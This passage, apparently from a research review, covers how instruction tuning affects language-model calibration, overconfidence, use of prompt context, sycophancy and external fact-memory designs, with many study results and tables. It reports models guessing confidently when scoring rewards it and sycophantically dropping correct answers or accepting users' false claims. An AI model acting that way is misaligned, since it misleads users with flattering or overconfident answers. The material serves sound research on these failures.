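| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points |
| A percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points |
| A scale from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points |

The researchers filled in the answers, so the model's "own" answers included options it would never have picked. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. This is partly true in normal use, since a model usually gives the answer it finds most probable. But it applies equally to every answer the model gives, so it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

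The pattern also held for school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options. But the prompts were not perfectly matched. When asking for a percentage, for example, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for some of the difference. They tested only tuned models for this bias, so we do not know whether tuning caused it.

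Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's doesn't change the model's weights, so damage to its stored facts cannot explain the difference in confidence. A simple partial remedy for this bias may be to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. The bias is separate from whether a model changes its answer after a user objects.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

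One proposed cause of overconfidence is the way benchmarks score answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give it partial credit. The nine include IFEval, the instruction-following test on which the Recall Rewrite model's extra refusals counted as failures.

Under this kind of scoring, even a wild guess pays, but a penalty for errors changes this. Suppose that the examiner wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. The examiner can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

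p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t at 90%, it costs 9. At 75% it costs 3, so a model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and should decline.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions and four models that were then among the strongest. They included the scoring rule in the question in some runs but not others. The table shows accuracy without a stated rule, and the average score when each wrong answer loses 1 point.

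| Model | Accuracy | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without the rule, Grok 4 gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty, and they declined more questions as the threshold rose. Some of the guessing was therefore a policy that a sentence in the prompt could change without altering the models' factual knowledge.

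The models did not adjust enough, though. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, even though the prompt set 75% as the threshold.

The study also tested a remedy in which each model answered twice and declined if the two answers were inconsistent. With no rule stated, this raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21 with 1 point deducted per error, but it lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would reject the change.

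The claim that developers do this, and that it makes their models overconfident, is based on incentives. Neither paper trained or selected models under different scoring rules to compare the results. The evidence is stronger when the score is a training reward, because Kang and colleagues found that the reward for "I don't know" determined whether reinforcement learning taught a model to guess or to abstain. Even then, scoring mainly explains why models attempt too many questions. The base and tuned models in the MMLU comparison had to choose one of four options, so a greater willingness to answer cannot explain why their probabilities became less accurate after tuning.

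### Why probabilities become too concentrated

Reinforcement learning could produce that effect directly. Take again the group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Suppose that the model answers A with probability q and earns 1 point when it is right. Its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. If q is read as confidence, the model is then 100% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time. It has lost no knowledge, and it scores higher than if it answered A only 60% of the time. The base model's training error was lowest when q was 60%, so the two kinds of training push the same probability towards different values.

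In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a general version of this argument for common reinforcement learning methods and extend it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers, whether or not the resulting probabilities match how often each answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a related account by Xiao and colleagues (2025), in which training on human preferences leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct.

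They also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Reward models are networks that learn from human judgements to score answers during reinforcement learning. A model trained to get high scores from them would learn to sound confident. This could explain why stated confidence rises. The arithmetic for A and B does not explain that, because it concerns only which answer the model gives.

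Supervised fine-tuning can apparently make probabilities too concentrated as well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' random choices departed from target distributions, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Tuned models were further from the targets than their base versions, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. According to the paper, the public description of Mistral's tuning mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

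The same Mistral model also became overconfident about facts, which is a separate problem from failing to make random choices in the right proportions. Proskurina and colleagues found that its ECE on MMLU, computed from the model's probabilities, rose from 1.2 points before tuning to 22.3 after. If the public description of its training is complete, the model became overconfident without reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the people or models that write training answers often have knowledge that the trained model lacks, a mismatch Gao described in 2021.

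### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

In March 2026, Xie and colleagues compared the methods directly. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks, which included reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, DPO for another, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, for the third. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the options. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

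| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both slightly lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. Only DPO made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. So the experiment shows supervised training repaired calibration much better than the other methods, and gives little evidence that the others damaged it further.

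It also cannot show what caused the original overconfidence, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning and its developers' other training. The supervised copy was trained on the tested tasks, including judging whether an answer was correct, and ordinary instruction data rarely offer such practice.

The trivia results are more informative about stored knowledge. After supervised training, accuracy on TriviaQA without supporting documents fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but ECE fell from 25.5 points to 5.0 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908. The model became much better calibrated without recalling more facts, so missing facts were not the main reason for its poor calibration.

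Xie and colleagues then let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The original model did so for 25% of questions at a threshold of 10%, and for only 31% at a threshold of 90%, because its confidence was nearly always close to zero or to 100%. After supervised training, the share ranged from under 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how cautious the system should be.

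### Is competition in the weights to blame?

None of these studies tests whether models become overconfident because facts and instructions compete for the same weights. A direct test could measure confidence on individual questions. If lost facts cause overconfidence, confidence should be most inflated on questions that the base model answers correctly but the tuned model gets wrong. The comparisons of base and tuned models report averages, so they don't show whether it is.

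The averages do show that overconfidence can appear without any overall loss of knowledge. In tests by Proskurina and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.8% on MMLU before tuning and 71.7% after, but its ECE rose from 4.4 points to 21.3. Mistral 7B's accuracy also stayed within 0.1 points, while its ECE rose by 21 points. The models may have forgotten some facts and gained an equal number of new ones, as Harmon and colleagues found in other models. But with accuracy unchanged, the rise in ECE must come from a change in confidence. Proskurina and colleagues measured that change separately, on a scale where 1 means the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 0 means it puts everything on one. Tuning lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.43 to 0.13 and the Mistral model's from 0.68 to 0.33.

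Further training does not always have this effect. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model trained further to specialise in code, on text without instructions, came slightly closer to the target distributions than its base model (0.168 against 0.203). Instruction tuning moved the same base model further away. This suggests that the kind of training matters more than whether shared weights change, though the test again involved random choices, not factual questions.

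Shared weights may still help overconfidence spread. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning made calibration worse in every language tested, including languages that were unlikely to be in the tuning data. The model had apparently learned to be overconfident in general, even in languages it had probably not been tuned on. Similarly, models trained on short factual answers became terse everywhere. One kind of training can affect a model's other behaviour in this way without the model losing any facts.

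Interference could still add to overconfidence. When new facts disturb old ones, as in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, a model may give a wrong answer with the confidence it once had in the right one. But on present evidence, the rewards and the training answers explain most of the overconfidence researchers have measured, and a model with a separate store of facts would still be exposed to both.

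### How often current models guess

When Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on its difficult factual questions. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. It includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

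hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers incorrectly, out of those it either answers incorrectly or declines. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets six wrong and declines four has a rate of 60%, though only 6% of its responses are wrong.

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. The published scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of roughly two-thirds.

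A model that guesses less does not necessarily know more. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong, out of the 32% that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Wrong answers made up 11% of the responses it did not get right, which together with the net score implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers, but Carbon was much better at declining when it did not know.

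A developer's models can also change quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, a news article, reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark's first version, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 88% is not strictly comparable with the Gemini 4 figures. But the new questions probably don't account for all of the fall from 88% to 11% or less. According to the article, Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's architecture or training methods, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the fall.

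## Does instruction tuning make models harder to correct?

A wrong answer does less harm if the user can correct it. The user can include a passage in the prompt that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, or object after the model answers. Tuning could affect these two kinds of correction differently. A passage conflicts only with parametric knowledge, but an objection also conflicts with the answer the model has already given, and tuned models tend to be overconfident in their answers.

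A model is often right to keep its answer. If a prompt claims that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, the model should still answer Moscow. A test that uses only false corrections can't distinguish a model that rejects every correction from one that rejects only false ones, so a fair test also needs cases where the model is wrong and the correction is true. Whether the correction is supported also matters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates pressure, which only asserts disagreement ("are you sure?"), from evidence, such as a reference note with relevant information. A good model would give little weight to pressure and much more to evidence.

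### Context reliance rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on the instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 steps, they measured context reliance, or how often a model follows a prompt that contradicts its parametric knowledge. In one test, the model had to name the capital of Afghanistan after reading a passage in which an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the government moves to Herat. Another test used biographies of 500 real people with details swapped.

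As Llama 2 trained on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the passages about world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, and scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long afterward. The other models and data sets showed the same rise and fall.

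Most of the passages were false, so ignoring them might have been the right response. One test ruled out that explanation by asking the model to write a phrase ending in "heavy" and giving it the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar saying ends in "fonder", but nothing in the request was false. Success on this test rose from 40% to 70% and then also fell with more training, so the model had become worse at following an instruction that conflicted with something it had memorised.

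Llama 2 became much more responsive to the prompt during tuning, then lost most of that gain. Its overall figure still ended slightly above the base model's.

Goyal and colleagues trace the loss to training examples in which the passage is redundant. Suppose an example includes the sentence "Emmy loved playing violin" and asks what Emmy played. The model can't answer without the passage. If the person is Einstein, it may already know. Their mathematical account uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which scores each possible answer y roughly as

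score(y) = a_passage × v_passage(y) + a_name × v_name(y)

Here a_passage and a_name are the shares of attention that go to the passage and to the name in the question, and each v measures how strongly that source supports y. The stored fact is in v_name. Early in training, the error is largest on examples like Emmy's, so gradient descent moves attention towards the passage. Once the model handles those well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's. In these examples, the passage and the stored fact both support the right answer, but the stored fact supports it more strongly, so moving attention back to the name lowers the error further. This shift does no harm when the passage and the stored fact agree, but it makes the model give the stored answer when they conflict.

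Three changes to the Alpaca data tested this explanation on Llama 2:

- About 5% of the examples named a country or its capital. Removing them did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so the model was not simply memorising the tested facts.
- Only about 30% of the examples came with a passage or other input. Training on those alone did not prevent the fall either, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause.
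- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the passage almost eliminated the fall.

The last result is good evidence that the training data caused the decline, since the network and the training method stayed the same. However, scores on the standard benchmarks were lower than with the full data.

Other remedies helped on only some of the tests. Goyal and colleagues added examples with altered facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca. Context reliance improved on the biographies, which resemble the added examples, but not on the famous quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, dropped from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that direct attention, which leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged, helped with world events but not with biographies or quotations.

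### Can tuned models still use what is in the prompt?

A model may overlook a passage even when nothing in it is controversial. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it, in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They tested the base and tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and most tuned versions missed more of the hidden sentence than their base versions did.

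The chat format accounted for much of the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, retrieval recovered and was sometimes better than the base model's. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, missed 7.9% of the key words with the markers and 4.2% without them. Removing the markers doesn't change the model's weights, so the tuned model must have still been able to find the sentence.

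With the markers in place, the models attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Forcing attention back towards the user's text cut Llama 2 13B's misses to 6.3%, so attention explains part of the loss but probably not all of it. The training data is again the likely cause, since Wang and colleagues found that few examples in common instruction sets depend much on text the user supplies.

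If the habit comes from the tuning data, different data should produce a different habit. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned two copies of each of three base models on about 29,000 examples, one copy with supporting passages and the other without. They then tested both on questions with passages that contradicted common knowledge.

| Base model | Tuned without passages | Tuned with passages |
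|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

In the Llama 3.1 model tuned with passages, 60.6% of the generated words drew most heavily on the passage, as measured by attention, compared with 23.6% in the copy not tuned this way. However, models tuned with passages did worse on questions that came without one.

Lee and colleagues also tried to combine the two abilities. A single model trained on a mixture did worse overall than a pair of models, with each question routed by whether it came with a passage. Interference within the shared weights might explain this result, but so might either of two other differences. The pair had twice as many weights as the single model, and the mixed training sets had a fixed total size, so adding examples of one type meant removing examples of the other.

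### Terse claims and coherent passages

*Rewired or Gated?* makes the most direct comparison of base and tuned models, using models with 3 to 4 billion weights from three families. Its terse prompts stated a false claim and then began the same sentence again, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Its coherent prompts put the same claim in a short passage with supporting detail, such as Messi's supposed career in the NBA. The table shows context reliance.

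| Model family | Terse claim: base | Terse claim: tuned | Coherent passage: base | Coherent passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuned models rejected most of the bare assertions but still accepted nearly all of the well-written falsehoods. Every claim was false, so a tuned model that completed the sentence with "football" was right, and the result shows scepticism rather than resistance to correction. They might also reject a short, true statement that corrects one of their mistakes, but the study did not test this.

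The two kinds of prompt are not perfectly comparable. The coherent passages repeated the false claim several times and ended with a question, so repetition or the question format may have contributed as much as the supporting detail. A base model given a sentence followed by its opening words may also just copy the sentence, which would overstate how much it relies on terse claims.

The study also looked for the attention heads that favour the prompt's answer or the stored one. Of the ten heads that mattered most with terse claims, eight or nine were the same before and after tuning, and only two or three heads in each model family switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. Tuning mostly changed how strongly the same heads acted. To test whether these heads affect which answer the model gives, the researchers replaced the activity of the five strongest prompt-favouring heads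 with its average. Context reliance in the base Gemma model dropped by 83 points, whereas doing the same to random heads in the same layers made almost no difference.

Larger chat models are more likely to accept terse claims. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with one-sentence false claims, each followed by a question about it. Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of the facts were obscure, and without the claim the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer for the claim to override. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also gave the false answer to 98.7% of the questions about the best-known third of subjects.

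The models switched to the false answer less often when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn, especially on well-known facts. In that setting, GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the best known. Instructions had an even larger effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The false sentence was in the prompt throughout, so most of this behaviour is a policy that users can change with an instruction. The comparison included no base models, so it can't show how tuning changed the policy.

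### Changing an answer after advice

In conversation, a model's own earlier answer affects how it treats a correction. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then received advice from a fictional AI adviser with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's answer, opposed it or was blank. Before the final choice, the researchers either left the model's first answer visible or hid it.

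Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. In a simpler task, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with an obviously wrong one, which the model usually changed, so it was not merely copying the visible answer. The preference for keeping a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model.

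The model also gave opposing advice too much weight, as a comparison with Bayes' rule shows. If the model is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, and the adviser picks the other option, the model's confidence should become

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, and the probability that the model is wrong and the adviser right is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The model's new confidence should be 0.225 / 0.4, or about 0.56, so it should be less sure but keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop that large would take its confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, and it would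 switch answers. When the advice agreed with its answer, Gemma adjusted its confidence by about the right amount.

By the same rule, a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was at least 96%. It still tended to switch when the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-option question, unless its confidence was above 77%.

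The same model therefore held on too firmly to an answer when it could see it and gave in too easily when it could not. When the answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the two biases partly cancelled out, leaving the model's final confidence only slightly too high.

Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in other models, including GPT-4o, but they don't name any base model among those they tested, so we can't attribute either bias to tuning. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make models too deferential, and leave testing this to future work. In one experiment, they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. It still changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer than when it couldn't (17.2% against 33.2%). Because this bias appears even when the task doesn't use stored facts,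 damage to those facts can't explain it.

### Giving way to users who are wrong

Many complaints about assistants are about the opposite problem, that they give in too easily. A model gives a right answer, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model apologises and changes its answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and agreement with a user's opinions.

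A count of changed answers mixes how much an objection influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these for prompts that suggest a particular wrong answer:

lead = log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

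A model's lead is the log of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds by at least that much. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. A tuned version with sharper probabilities might give them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 in both models changes only the base model's answer. Tuning tends to concentrate probabilities in this way, so a tuned model can become harder to correct just because it is overconfident.

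Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claims than to an unreliable source's. Tuned models ranked the sources in the same order but held their answers more firmly. But when the user simply objected after the model had answered, base models largely kept their correct answers, while every tuned version gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. When the objection named an alternative, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

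*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that models abandoned right answers to factual questions less often after full post-training than before it, when challenged with rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. The rate fell from 65.9% to 42.6% in SmolLM3, from 78.4% to 67.9% in OLMo 3 and from 59.0% to 45.7% in Tülu 3. However, agreement with users' opinions rose from about 72% to more than 91% in all three models.

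Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement over facts. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of answer letters directly. Yang and colleagues had another model judge free text, and they had to discard many replies in which a base model had started inventing its own questions. A base model may also write a concession because one is likely to come next in a dialogue full of arguments. For bare objections, the results from Yao and colleagues are more convincing, since they compared answers the models gave with equal confidence. But they cite another group that found small base models gave way to a bare challenge about half the time, so the matter isn't settled.

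Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training is responsible for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that it was mostly in place after supervised fine-tuning and that training on preferences raised it in only four of nine comparisons. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Most of the preference data for that model paired a preferred answer from a strong model with a rejected one from a weak model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that searches of the data found almost no sign of sycophancy. The trait may instead come from the models that wrote the answers. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of these models, the trained model tended to be more sycophantic when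 the writer of the preferred answers was more sycophantic relative to the writer of the rejected ones.

Rewards can have the same effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. For example, if 30% of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user but 50% of its high-scoring answers do, training towards high scores will raise the share of agreeing answers above 30%.

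Suppressing this behaviour can make a model harder to correct. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, objected to every answer, right or wrong, with the same sentence and no reason. If a is the model's accuracy before the objection, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B started at 66% on multiple-choice questions. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens after an objection before giving its final answer, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by about 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). When it could write only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A test that cuts replies short therefore makes objections look more harmful than they are. Lee then changed the model's internal activity in a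 way that stopped it from abandoning any right answers, but this also prevented nearly all corrections of wrong ones. All the models in the study were tuned, so the study does not show what tuning contributed.

Models can also accept a user's false statement without being pressed to. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had seven models respond to students and professors who mentioned a false statement while asking for search terms or papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, often indirectly. Most of them flagged the same statements more often when the prompt asked whether the statements were true. When a model flagged a statement only if asked about it, the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to correct the user.

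### Could interference cause either fault?

In *Rewired or Gated?*, small models followed terse false claims in the prompt much less often after tuning, whereas weaker stored facts should have made them follow the prompt more often. Tuning also doesn't seem to have damaged the part of the network that weighs the prompt against memory. The same heads still determine which one the model follows, and it still follows a coherent passage almost every time. In other models, removing the chat markers restored access to text in the prompt. These results look more like a learned preference than damage. Goyal and colleagues nearly prevented the late drop in context reliance by removing some training examples, which suggests that the data caused it.

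Instruction tuning can sharpen a model's output probabilities without any loss of knowledge, and sharper probabilities add to the model's resistance to correction. The tendency to give way to users is explained separately, by the training answers and rewards. Models that recognise a falsehood when asked about it directly, but do not correct it when a user mentions it, have not forgotten the fact.

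Interference could still make some answers easier to overturn. When a model learns new facts, an old answer's lead over competing answers can shrink, so weaker pushback from a user would be enough to change it. Models give up obscure facts more easily, which fits this idea, but those facts were probably weaker from the start. None of these studies checked whether the answers that tuned models give up are the ones that tuning had weakened.

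## Would storing facts outside the main network help?

If facts and instruction-following damage each other because they share weights, storing them separately should reduce the damage. Training only the attention layers partly separates them, but the model then learns few new facts. A less restrictive method adds memory layers, which hold a large table of slots and read only a few of them for each token. Fine-tuning then updates only the slots that the new examples use most.

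*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that a model trained with sparse memory finetuning learned more of its target facts than with full fine-tuning or LoRA, and forgot much less trivia and school mathematics. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues found that the method raised a small instruction-tuned Qwen model's score on medical exam questions by 2.5 points, less than full fine-tuning or LoRA did, while its general scores stayed within about a point of where they started. They measured forgetting with trivia questions and by testing how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, so we don't know whether it still followed instructions as well as before.

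Other designs add a separate memory for facts, either during pre-training or after the model is trained. The model may then recall more because it has more capacity to store facts, so better recall doesn't show that the design removed interference. Researchers would need to compare the design with a single network of equal size and compute, and test instruction-following, calibration and response to correction as well as recall.

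### Blocks of weights for rare facts

A team at Apple first released a design of this kind in October 2025. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, pair a small "anchor" model, which takes part in every answer, with a large bank of extra weights:

1. A separate model represents each of 3.2 billion web documents as a list of numbers. An algorithm sorts the documents by similarity into 16 clusters, splits each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeats this down to a fourth level.
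2. Each cluster in the first three levels has its own block of weights, with larger blocks for broader topics.
3. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and fetches the matching blocks.
4. The fetched blocks widen the anchor's feed-forward layers while it answers.

Each training document updates the anchor and the blocks for its own clusters, but no other blocks. Common knowledge and general skills should therefore end up in the anchor, and rare facts in the blocks.

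The table shows average accuracy on seven tests that depend on specific knowledge, such as TriviaQA. In the middle column of results, the anchor used one extra block of the same size for every question.

| Anchor weights | Weights fetched / in bank | Ordinary model | One block for all questions | Blocks fetched by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million / 4.6 billion | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
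| 410 million | 50 million / 12.7 billion | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million / 21.1 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The ordinary models were trained on only half as much text as the others, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, fetching blocks by topic added 3.6 to 4.6 points. It helped most with rare facts. For the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, the largest model's accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 17% to 83%.

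The bank adds a modest amount of computation. Training the smallest version with its bank takes less than 1.7 times the compute of training the anchor alone, and the largest version took about 5% longer to write a 40-token answer. But the smallest version's bank holds 29 times as many weights as its anchor, so extra capacity could explain much of the improvement.

Sorting by topic may also fail to prevent the interference that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Pouransari and colleagues argue that models forget rare facts because they train on dissimilar documents, which their design keeps apart. But in the experiments with invented places, new facts did the most harm when they used names similar to those in the old facts. Documents about similar places would often update the same blocks.

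One result suggests that storing rare facts elsewhere helps the anchor. On tests of common knowledge, the 410-million-weight anchor scored 55.5% with the one-size-fits-all block, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. But the block added 12% more weights, and the two models followed different training schedules.

Adding a bank to a finished model can also lower its common-knowledge scores. Banks raised specific-knowledge scores by 3.9 points in both Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but common-knowledge scores fell by 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively, even though the original weights were frozen. Pouransari and colleagues suspect that the text they used to train the banks was worse than the models' original training data.

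### Facts that the model looks up

Limited-memory language models go further by moving facts out of the weights and into a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a small model to mark up Wikipedia before training. Where the text says that Napoleon was born in 1769, for example, the marked-up version contains a request for his date of birth, followed by the answer. The training loss excludes the answer's tokens, so the model learns to make the request without being directly trained to memorise the date.

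These requests had to name an entity and a relation, which suits a date of birth better than a more complicated fact. In July 2026, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, removed this restriction. Their model, Co-LMLM, can retrieve any short piece of text:

1. When it is about to state a fact, the model produces a special marker.
2. The system compares the model's internal state at the marker with the keys in the store, and picks the closest match.
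3. It inserts the matching text into the model's context, and the model continues writing.

Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) + 0.25 × L_match

where the sum skips every token inside a marked fact. L_match is low when the state at a marker resembles the model's state after reading a question that the fact answers, and differs from its states after other questions. After training, the system runs the model over the marked-up text and saves its state at each marker as the key for the fact that follows.

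The table gives results for models with 360 million weights. In the "ordinary model with search", the prompt also contained four passages from Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with search | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 42.5% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA (rare subjects) | 18.9% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard facts) | 1.3% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
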